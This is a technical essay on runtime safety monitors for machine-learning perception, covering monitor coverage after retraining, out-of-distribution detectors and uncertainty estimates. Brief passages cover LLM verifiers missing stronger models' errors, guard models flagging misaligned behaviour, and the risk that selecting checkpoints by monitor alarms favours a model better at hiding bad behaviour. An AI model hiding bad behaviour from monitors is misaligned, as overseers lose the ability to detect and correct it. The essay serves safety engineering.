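Engineers can list the ways an output can be wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) does this for the modules of a driving system. An object detector, for instance, may miss an object or misclassify it. Such a list can be nearly complete, since an obstacle can only be missing, invented, misplaced or mislabelled. But a single detection rate rarely holds for every failure under an entry. A brightness check may catch most pedestrians missed in fog, but none of those missed because they are wearing winter coats and the network learned from summer images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses the winter coats as an example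 of a shift in content. A list of causes would be a better basis for predicting detection, but nobody would know when it was complete.

A neural network also has a failure rate, despite IEC's warning about systematic failures. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, model a program that does the main task and a checker that raises an alarm when the result looks wrong. If neither changes, only the inputs from the environment are random. Engineers can therefore estimate a network's failure rate by testing it for long enough, but the estimate applies only to that version under the conditions tested.

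The assumption that the test itself works holds about as well as before for the monitor's electronics. But a learned monitor can also have systematic failures that no hardware self-test will find. The safe state still has to be reachable. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, notes that methods which hand over to a backup controller require a recoverable state and an effective controller. The words "in time" make this requirement part of the definition of coverage, so engineers have to check it, not assume it.

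The stable mix is the premise that fails most clearly.

### Why the mix of failures matters

Popov and Strigini illustrate the problem with a program that computes the sine of a positive number to within 5%. Their checker raises an alarm if the result is greater than 1, or if it exceeds the input by more than a small margin. A faulty program that always returned 2 would trigger an alarm on every input, but one that always returned 0 would never trigger an alarm, despite being wrong almost everywhere. The checker's coverage is 100% for the first program and zero for the second. They conclude that a checker's coverage "cannot even be defined" without assuming a particular program, or a distribution of programs.

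Most of this difficulty does not arise for hardware, because physics keeps the mix of faults fairly constant. If engineers expose a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, with the same types of particle hitting the same places, faults occur more often, but there is no reason for their mix to change. The coverage estimate becomes doubtful only if a new fault arrives before the system has dealt with the last one. The mix of design faults is not constant in this way. Popov and Strigini point out that the chance of detecting an artificially inserted bug may be unrelated to the chance of detecting real ones. The same doubt applies to a monitor that engineers test on images with artificial fog or noise, because its score depends on the mix of corruptions they chose.

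Retraining deliberately changes a network's mix of failures. Suppose a car's radar monitor catches 95% of the cases in which the network misses a vehicle, but only 20% of those in which it misses a pedestrian, because pedestrians reflect radar weakly. Engineers then retrain the network, and it becomes much better at detecting vehicles and slightly worse at detecting pedestrians.

| Dangerous failures per million kilometres | Before retraining | After retraining |
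|---|---|---|
| Type A | 90 | 9 |
| Type B | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 25 |
| Type A missed by the monitor | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Type B missed by the monitor | 8 | 12.8 |
| Total missed | 12.5 | 13.25 |
| Coverage | 87.5% | 47% |

The car is less safe even though the network fails a quarter as often as before. An engineer who relied on the old coverage of 87.5% would expect the monitor to miss about 3 of the 25 failures, but it misses more than 13.

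The monitor misses 80% of type B failures and 5% of type A failures, so one additional type B failure cancels the benefit of removing 16 type A failures. Retraining removed 81 type A failures and added 6 type B failures. The first change reduced the number of missed failures by about 4, and the second increased it by almost 5. If type B failures had stayed at 10, the monitor would have missed only 8.45 failures. Coverage would still have fallen, to about 56%, as it did when the controller in the hardware example got a more reliable memory.

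According to Popov and Strigini, a change to a component is guaranteed to help only if it corrects some failures and introduces none. In ordinary software, a programmer can sometimes argue that a small repair meets this condition. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so it is hard to rule out new failures on inputs the old version handled correctly.

### Five versions of a driving network

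In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a network by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to drive in the open-source simulator CARLA. The network controlled the car directly from sensor data. They saved the network's weights at five points during training and tested each checkpoint as a separate driver.

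The monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It compared two consecutive scans from a lidar, a laser scanner that the driving network did not use, to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle. If the obstacle was within braking distance, the monitor triggered the emergency brakes.

Each checkpoint drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the harder levels doubled one or both. A drive ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues recorded each drive without the monitor and then replayed the same actions with it. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

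They define coverage as the number of crashes that the monitor prevented divided by the number that occurred without it. This is slightly stricter than counting timely alarms, because the brakes also have to work. These are the results at the default traffic level:

| Checkpoint | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
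| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between the second and fifth checkpoints, the extra training cut the network's crash rate without the monitor by 42%, or 0.21 crashes per kilometre. Coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The number of crashes the monitor prevented per kilometre fell by almost exactly 0.21 too, so the crash rate with the monitor active barely changed. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to handle the situations in which the monitor used to help, and that the remaining ones may have been too hard for the monitor.

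The reversal is clearest with twice as many vehicles, where the fifth checkpoint crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Averaged over all four traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. If coverage had stayed at the second checkpoint's level, the rate would have fallen to 0.107, so an engineer who assumed constant coverage would have underestimated crashes by 39%.

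The 19-percentage-point drop in coverage is probably too large to be due to chance. Each traffic level had 600 scenarios, and if most of them ended in a crash, chance would typically shift a coverage figure by about two percentage points. The evidence that training made the whole system less safe is weaker. With the monitor active, the fifth checkpoint was safer than the first, third and fourth at every traffic level, and only the second was safer than the fifth. All five checkpoints also came from a single training run, and Terrosi and colleagues call for repeating the training to find out how likely each outcome is.

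The paper also acknowledges that the car was immature. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about every three and a half kilometres. The paper presents the result as proof that the effect exists, not as numbers expected to carry over to real vehicles. The result shows that a safety argument cannot simply assume such surprises won't happen, but not how common they are.

The set-up also favoured the monitor, because false alarms could not cause accidents in the simulation but can on a real road. In the tests with twice as many vehicles, the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% of safe simulation steps for the first checkpoint to 0.8% for the fifth. At ten steps a second, 0.8% is nearly 300 false alarms per hour of safe driving.

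### Later evidence from language models

The closest later test seems to be of language models checking each other's answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the solutions of all 15. The checker received the problem and a proposed solution but no answer key, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The share of wrong solutions it rejected corresponds roughly to coverage, although Zhou and colleagues count every wrong answer, not only dangerous ones.

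Nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of errors when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can spot without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

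At these detection rates, the checker misses 32% of the weaker model's errors and 83% of the stronger model's. The stronger model would have to make at least 61% fewer errors than the weaker one to keep the number of undetected errors from rising. This is only a rough guide, because Zhou and colleagues measured the rates on problems that every model got wrong at least once, and two Qwen models may share more blind spots than models from different developers.

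The experiment supports the claim that coverage falls as the monitored model improves, but not the claim that the combined system gets worse. On one group of mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's solve rate was 10.3 percentage points lower than that of the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the larger model still led, but by only 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues also compared different models, whereas Terrosi and colleagues compared one model at different stages of training.

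Carmakers collect data from their fleets to retrain their networks, and Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on the monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further. It plausibly would, since retraining would tend to fix the failures that the monitor can already detect and leave the rest. In the radar example, the engineers would collect type A failures but not type B.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents a more relaxed view. If developers choose between checkpoints by how often a monitor raises an alarm, they might accidentally select a model that is better at hiding bad behaviour. The paper says this effect should be minor in practice and outweighed by the safety benefits. That may be right about selection, but Terrosi and colleagues found that ordinary training was enough to cause a large drop in coverage, and they reported no selection of this kind.

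### What to measure again after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the network requires a new assessment of the network and monitor together. They call it illusory to assess the two separately. In a separate assessment, engineers would measure the monitor's diagnostic coverage (DC) once, measure the failure rate of each new network, and multiply that rate by (1 − DC) to get the rate of undetected failures. This would save a great deal of testing, because network failures are much more common than accidents of the whole system.

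After retraining, engineers need to know how often the new network fails dangerously and what share of those failures the monitor catches in time. Replaying the old network's failures through the new one shows which it has corrected, but cannot reveal errors in scenes that the old network handled well. Engineers also need to measure the false alarm rate again. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds response delays and the feasibility of recovery to these measurements, and calls for checking the network, monitor and backup controller together whenever one of them changes. It also warns that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

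After retraining a network, engineers must rebuild some monitors before measuring their diagnostic coverage. If a monitor stores each neuron's normal range, retraining makes those ranges obsolete. A detector that compares images with the training data needs updating if that data has changed. A rule that checks the car's position against a map detects departures from the operating domain just as well as before, but engineers still have to find out how the new network performs inside that domain.

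The new measurement also has to weight each driving condition by the number of failures in it, as the hardware calculation weights failure modes. If most failures happen at night and the monitor is weaker then, a plain average of the day and night detection rates overstates coverage. Popov and Strigini show that such averaging can overstate or understate coverage, depending on whether the monitor does worse or better where the network fails most.

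Measuring coverage becomes harder as networks improve, because there are fewer failures to measure it on. In the radar example, a million kilometres of testing produced 100 failures before retraining and 25 afterwards. An estimate of 47% from 25 failures is compatible with a true coverage of roughly 30% to 65%. The engineers would have to drive four million kilometres to collect 100 failures again. They can produce failures faster in a simulator, but the simulated failures must occur in the same proportions as those on the road.

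## Out-of-distribution detectors

Because dangerous failures are rare, engineers often have to build a monitor without any examples of them. An out-of-distribution detector needs only the training data. Engineers use this data to model familiar inputs, and the detector raises an alarm when a new input differs too much from them. The detector is a good safety monitor only if unfamiliar inputs and dangerous errors largely coincide.

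### How detectors score an input

A detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it is. The simplest detectors compute this score from the image alone. Dario and colleagues say that image properties such as brightness and contrast can help specify an operating domain. An engineer could compute the average brightness of every training image and set limits that contain 99% of these values. The limits would flag images from a dark tunnel or a broken camera, but would probably miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume, who barely changes an image's brightness.

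Another method uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on familiar images, such as street scenes, so it tends to rebuild those well and distort anything strange. The score is the reconstruction error, for instance the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one such monitor that also checks whether the compressed version is typical. Plain grey fog could still get a low reconstruction error, because it has hardly any detail to get wrong.

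Distance-based detectors use the monitored model's own features, the values that it computes in a layer near its output. For each class of object, engineers calculate the average feature values μ over the training images. They also calculate a covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If a new image has features z, its squared Mahalanobis distance from a class is

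D² = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class as its score. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An image with the values 1.5 and 1.5 is at a distance of about 1.5, but an image with 1.5 and −1.5 is at a distance of about 6.7. Neither value is unusual by itself, so separate limits on the two features would accept both images. A nearest-neighbour detector instead stores the features of many training images and measures the distance to the closest ones. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data but needs more memory.

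Output-based detectors are the easiest to add. A classifier first computes a raw value ℓ, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these values into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The detector treats the largest softmax output as the network's confidence and raises an alarm if it is too low, but this can work badly. In the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence. Dividing all logits by 3 before applying softmax, and rejecting anything below 60% confidence, filtered out many of the clothing pictures with little effect on the digits.

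Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 10, 4 and 3 give a confidence of 99.7%, and so do 3, −3 and −4, although the second set may indicate a much weaker match. The energy score, log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), also depends on how large the logits ℓⱼ are. It is about 10 for the first set and 3 for the second, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Activation-box monitors widen the neuron ranges described earlier, which together form a box, by a small margin at both ends. A single box can contain a lot of empty space, so some versions first group the training images into clusters and draw a box around each. Others use the interval that contains about 95% of each neuron's values. If a layer had 64 independent neurons, only about 4% of familiar images would have every neuron inside its interval, so these monitors reject an image only when more than a few neurons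 fall outside. A related method records only whether each neuron is on or off and rejects patterns that differ too much from all the stored ones.

Guérin and colleagues found an easy way to improve a box monitor by building its boxes only from training images that the network classified correctly. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Excluding misclassified images raised the average share of network errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%. About a third of the alarms were false in both cases.

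Boxes also help with verification. Proving that no image leads to an unsafe output is usually too hard, but engineers may be able to prove that no neuron values inside the box do, because that proof involves only the later layers. The monitor then checks during operation that the values stay inside the box.

### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score s(x) into an alarm, engineers choose a threshold λ. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) writes the rule as

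g(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ λ, and g(x) = 0 if s(x) < λ

where 1 means that the detector treats the input as out-of-distribution. For scores such as softmax confidence and energy, where a low value is suspicious, engineers reverse the sign first.

Engineers usually set the threshold with familiar images that they did not use to build the detector. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, monitored a network that finds objects in street scenes. They calculated each neuron's normal interval from 500 images and scored each image by the share of neurons outside their intervals. They then scored another 100 familiar images. If three of those 100 score at least as high as a new image, the new image gets a p-value of 3%. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen limit.

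A limit of 5% rejects roughly one familiar image in twenty. At ten frames a second, it would raise about 1,800 alarms per hour of ordinary driving. Engineers would need well over 100 comparison images to lower the rate to one in a thousand.

Engineers could instead calculate the threshold from an assumed distribution, but this is risky because the assumption may be wrong. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only 88.9%. An engineer who assumes a bell curve and expects 0.3% of familiar values to fall outside the limits could therefore find that up to 11% do.

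### The argument from unfamiliarity to danger

The argument for using such a detector as a safety monitor has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Dangerous errors come mostly from unfamiliar inputs.
2. The detector recognises unfamiliar inputs.
3. So the detector catches most dangerous errors.

Dangerous errors are more likely to come mostly from unfamiliar inputs when such inputs are common and the network rarely fails on familiar ones. Suppose one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the camera network makes a dangerous error on 30% of the unfamiliar images and 1% of the familiar ones. A million images then produce 300 errors on unfamiliar images and 9,990 on familiar ones, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only about 3% of the errors. If the network made a hundred times fewer errors on familiar images, the same detector would catch about 75%.

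*XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) examines a model that helps manage computing resources and takes eight processor counters as input. The counter values were noticeably different when the model made its largest errors, so these errors were not random. This seems to support the premise that large errors occur on unfamiliar inputs, but the paper labels an input as out-of-distribution if the model's error on it exceeds 2.2%, which makes the premise true by definition.

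Guérin and colleagues provide better evidence because they labelled the images independently of the network's errors. Their simulated perfect detector still missed errors on ordinary images. Real detectors may catch some of these errors by accident, since a misclassified image often produces unusual neuron values. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, measured how many. They set each monitor to accept 90% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly, so a monitor that raised alarms at random would catch about 10% of the errors.

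| Monitor | Errors caught on familiar photographs (CIFAR-10) | Errors caught on familiar German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier interval monitor | 11% | 41% |
| Interval monitor with three clusters | 22% | 50% |

The earlier monitor was barely better than chance on the photographs, and a Mahalanobis detector caught 24% of the errors. Each of these monitors also rejected one in ten correct outputs, which would mean thousands of false alarms per hour in a car.

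Unfamiliar inputs also often cause no error. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They tried seven types of change, such as changes to the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction. The robot still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 runs, and runs with the same type of change could end differently. Knowing that an input was unfamiliar was therefore not enough to predict failure.

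Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow. Suppose the network makes dangerous errors on 100 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs. A detector that flags only the other 900 has a detection rate of 90% but catches none of the errors. This case is extreme, but there is a reason the detector might miss the same inputs that the network gets wrong.

### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

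Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier does not require it to learn what distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network computed very similar features for cats and dogs because its training had not required it to distinguish them. A Mahalanobis detector did barely better than chance at recognising the dogs as unfamiliar. The same overlap makes the network more likely to classify a dog as a cat, so the misclassification and the detector's failure to flag it can have a single cause.

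Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, counting ties as half. The dog experiment gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

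Li and colleagues trained a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the best result any detector could get from a network's features. Real detectors lack this advantage because engineers don't know in advance which unfamiliar inputs will occur. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, even this classifier could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar images from familiar ones. With the largest network tested, it still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC of 1. Real detectors did worse, partly because most features were irrelevant to telling the two kinds of image apart. Choosing the right features for each test set improved the Mahalanobis detector by over ten percentage points on average, but features that helped on one set could hurt on another.

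Output-based detectors have a different problem, because a network can have low confidence on a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. A network can also have high confidence on an input unlike anything in its training data, such as a close-up of a striped texture. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, output-based detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

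Training the network to be uncertain about a collection of unusual images might make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection on most sets of new object types but made the network over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. That loss may outweigh the benefit in a car, where the network must recognise pedestrians in rain and poor light.

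*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) compares detectors that engineers can add to a trained network and finds that they perform poorly when images change only slightly. For larger changes, most reach an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.76. The detector also has to suit the network's task. *CURE-OOD* (2026) studies networks that predict patient survival, where a larger output means higher risk, not greater confidence. For these networks, some scores designed for classifiers rank familiar inputs as less familiar than unfamiliar ones.

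Unfamiliarity scores can still be useful when combined with other evidence. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests guard models, which are trained to flag misaligned behaviour by language models. Adding two unfamiliarity scores, one based on Mahalanobis distance and one on how predictable the text is, raised the average detection rate for failures by seven percentage points. The combination did better than the guard model alone on all but one dataset.

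### Why AUROC is not diagnostic coverage

The perfect detector in the earlier example has an AUROC of 1 but catches only 3% of the dangerous errors. AUROC measures how well a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, while diagnostic coverage concerns only inputs on which the network fails dangerously. AUROC also does not account for how often each failure occurs or whether the alarm comes in time.

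AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the thresholds a car could use. Suppose detector A scores 80% of unfamiliar images above every familiar image but cannot distinguish the other 20% from familiar ones. Detector B scores every unfamiliar image above 90% of familiar images but below the other 10%, perhaps because those contain strong glare. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but if engineers allow one false alarm per thousand familiar images, A detects 80% of the unfamiliar images and B detects none.

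Researchers can instead compute AUROC for errors by comparing the detector's scores for wrong outputs with its scores for correct ones. This is closer to the purpose of a monitor, but it still summarizes performance across all thresholds and gives harmless errors the same weight as dangerous ones.

Guérin and colleagues tested whether judging monitors by how well they recognise unfamiliar images identifies the best one. They compared six monitors in the 54 scenarios described earlier, some of which used images manipulated by an attacker. Two monitors used features (a Mahalanobis detector and a box monitor) and four used outputs (softmax confidence and energy, each with and without a step that clips very large neuron values). They scored each monitor on recognising unfamiliar images and on catching errors, then applied a statistical test to every pair of monitors.

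The two comparisons gave different results. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. The benefit of clipping was also clearer for detecting errors. An engineer who chose a monitor from the usual benchmarks could therefore have picked the wrong one. The comparison somewhat favoured most of the monitors, because Guérin and colleagues set each one's threshold to give the best balance between missed detections and false alarms. Engineers would need labelled examples to find that threshold.

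*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors had a high AUROC for many kinds of unfamiliar image, but that the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. The score alone is therefore little help in telling a harmless change from one that makes the network fail.

### The choice of test images

A detector's result also depends on which familiar and unfamiliar images researchers choose. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors for models that match images with text, using 17 different sets of familiar images. The detectors' ranking changed repeatedly from set to set. Every detector had at least one set on which it accepted 95% of the familiar images but also more than 80% of the unfamiliar ones.

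Much of the variation comes from the difference between softmax and energy described above. Softmax scores work well for familiar images that match one class much better than the others, but they discard the absolute strength of the best match, which distinguishes other familiar images. On a set of bird photographs, a softmax detector accepted 23% of the unfamiliar images, while one that used the largest logit accepted 2%. On ImageNet, the softmax detector did better. De la Jara and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence and reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.6% with softmax alone to 30.5%.

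Some test sets are flawed as well. De la Jara and colleagues found a duplicate of an ImageNet image in a collection of supposedly unfamiliar photographs. Researchers also disagree about what counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues treat a blurred photograph of a cat as unfamiliar, whereas the "full-spectrum" tests in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) count altered images of known objects as familiar, so the same alarm would be correct in one test and false in the other.

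A detector can also give a different verdict on the same image if engineers build the detector from a different sample of familiar images. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) therefore distinguishes how reproducible a verdict is from how unfamiliar the input is and how likely the network is to be wrong. Henriksson (2020), in *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications*, found that small variations in the monitored network could also drastically change a detector's performance. This is another reason to measure a monitor again after retraining the network.

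### Rejection as a precaution

Defenders of these detectors can reply that an alarm on an unfamiliar input is justified even if the network is right. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety claims hold only for the stated operating domain. Their example is a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The network might read the sign correctly, but tests on European signs give engineers little reason to expect that.

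*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some altered images make the task ill-posed, with no correct answer to find, and that a system should then discard the network's output. If mud covers the camera lens, for example, no network can determine whether a pedestrian is ahead. The paper accepts that no universal boundary separates changes that a network should handle from changes that a detector should reject. Li and colleagues put more weight on handling changes than on rejecting them, because users often want a network to work on noisy images or images from a different hospital.

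The precautionary argument is reasonable, but it only justifies using a detector to enforce the limits of what engineers have tested, as the snow monitor described earlier does. Engineers cannot treat the detector's reliability at flagging inputs outside those limits as coverage of the network's failures, because many failures may happen within them.

The value of the precaution also depends on what the system does after an alarm. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, stopping the robot whenever conditions were unfamiliar would have prevented 649 failures but also interrupted 751 runs that would have succeeded. This may be acceptable for a robot arm that can pause safely, but much less so for a car on a motorway.

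### Designing from the operating domain

If the purpose is to enforce limits, engineers can start from the operating domain instead of a general notion of unfamiliarity. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that every input the detector accepts should lie inside the operating domain and be one on which the network is certain. The network's error rate on inputs where it is certain should also be below a fixed limit. The paper counts an output as correct if the network reports that it is uncertain, since the system can then respond safely.

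This approach lets engineers measure undetected errors directly. They need to show that the network is rarely wrong on the inputs the detector accepts, and they don't need to decide how unfamiliar the rejected ones are. A detector that rejects everything would meet this requirement, so they also have to limit false alarms.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest testing the requirements statistically on data from a fleet of cars. To show with 95% confidence that the network is wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 accepted images, engineers would need about 30,000 independent images with no errors. Consecutive video frames are too similar to count as independent. The data must also include conditions outside the domain, such as snow for a car that should not drive in it, to test whether the detector rejects them. Carmakers could collect such data by first selling the sensors as part of a driver assistance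 system, which people use in all kinds of weather.

The network's own confidence would be an unreliable measure of certainty. Cheng, Wu and colleagues propose making small random changes to an image and checking whether the network's output stays the same. A stable output can still be wrong, so they also check whether the network is correct on the original image.

Some limits are unsuitable for an image-based detector. If a car is allowed to drive only in Munich, its detector is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city. A map and a position sensor can enforce that limit much more easily. Cheng, Wu and colleagues recommend that engineers describe the domain by features visible in the images, such as the weather or the appearance of pedestrians.

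Experts usually define the operating domain by hand, and they may overlook combinations of conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it from recorded data, which can reveal how conditions depend on each other. But if engineers use the same data to train the network, the domain will have the same gaps as the training set.

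A check of the operating domain cannot detect when a network fails on an ordinary input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes an additional monitor for a network that guides aircraft landings. Researchers first identify the internal features that the network relies on for its estimate. The monitor then rejects an image if those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the network's output is confident.

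## Uncertainty estimates and learned failure predictors

To catch the errors a network makes on ordinary inputs, engineers can estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. The estimate can come from the network's own outputs or from a second model trained on the network's past mistakes. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold.

### What the estimates compute

The simplest estimate is softmax confidence, which can also signal unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis, describes it as the first method for selective classification, in which a classifier answers if its highest class probability reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Softmax confidence takes almost no computation, but it reflects only one run of one network.

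Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times on one image, switching off a different random set of neurons each time. The monitor averages the softmax outputs. If five runs give probabilities of 0.95, 0.40, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.75 for a pedestrian, the average is 0.65, and the wide spread also suggests that the network is uncertain. An alarm can use the average, the spread, or the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more classes.

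A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, usually with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The monitor averages their outputs and raises an alarm in the same way. It can't catch an error that all the networks make with high confidence.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs. Ensembles gave the best trade-off between errors and rejections on all three. An ensemble of five networks was enough for good results, whereas dropout needed 10 to 20 runs. In VGG-16, a larger network, the dropout runs barely differed from each other, so their spread was almost useless as a measure of uncertainty. Running time also limits the number of runs. At ten frames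 a second, a network that takes 20 milliseconds per image can run only five times before the next frame arrives.

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a confidence value. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, built such a monitor for traffic signs. They set aside some labelled images and gave each one a nonconformity score, for instance the number of its 40 nearest neighbours in the training data that have a different label. For a new image, the monitor calculates the score the image would have with each possible label. It adds a label to the set if the share of set-aside images that score at least as high exceeds a chosen error level ε.

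The alarm sounds if the set holds more than one label. An empty set means no label fits, and the monitor reports this separately. For one image of a 60 km/h sign, the set contained 50, 60 and 80 km/h at an error level ε of 0.2%, 50 and 60 at 0.5%, and only 60 at 1%. A lower ε produces larger sets and more alarms, but the sets are more likely to contain the correct label. That probability is at least 1 − ε, provided that new images come from the same distribution as the set-aside ones.

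### Calibration and confident errors

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the condition for perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the correct one and P̂ the model's confidence. For example, 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), attribute this to training labels that assign all the probability to the correct class. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before applying softmax. Engineers choose the constant on labelled data.

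Calibration does not get rid of confident errors. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier processes 10,000 inputs and makes 400 errors:

| Confidence | Inputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,000 | 90 |
| 80% | 800 | 160 |
| 25% | 200 | 150 |

A threshold of 90% rejects the bottom two groups and catches 310 of the 400 errors (77.5%). The other 90 errors have the same confidence as 8,910 correct outputs, so any threshold that catches them rejects every input. Calibration guarantees that such errors exist, because it requires one in a hundred outputs with 99% confidence to be wrong.

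*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) concludes that calibration and the ranking of outputs by confidence are independent requirements, and that an alarm with a cut-off needs only the ranking. For example, a classifier that reported 96% confidence for all 10,000 inputs and was right on 9,600 of them would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct outputs. A classifier that reported 0.91 for every wrong output and 0.92 for every correct one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two scores would flag every error and no correct output.

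Temperature scaling can change the ranking of images by confidence, although *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) says it does not. The ranking is certain to stay the same only with two classes. With ten classes, one image might have logits of 3 and 2 for two classes and very low values for the rest, while another has 3.5 for one class and 0 for the other nine. Their confidences are 73% and 79%. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these to 62% and 39%, so a threshold of 50% would now reject the image that originally had the higher confidence.

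Researchers disagree about whether calibration helps detect failures. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites a claim that most calibration methods harm detection because they make it harder to separate correct outputs from wrong ones by their confidence, but it argues that suitable methods can help in certain tasks. Engineers can check this for their own network by comparing how many errors the alarm catches before and after calibration, at the same false alarm rate.

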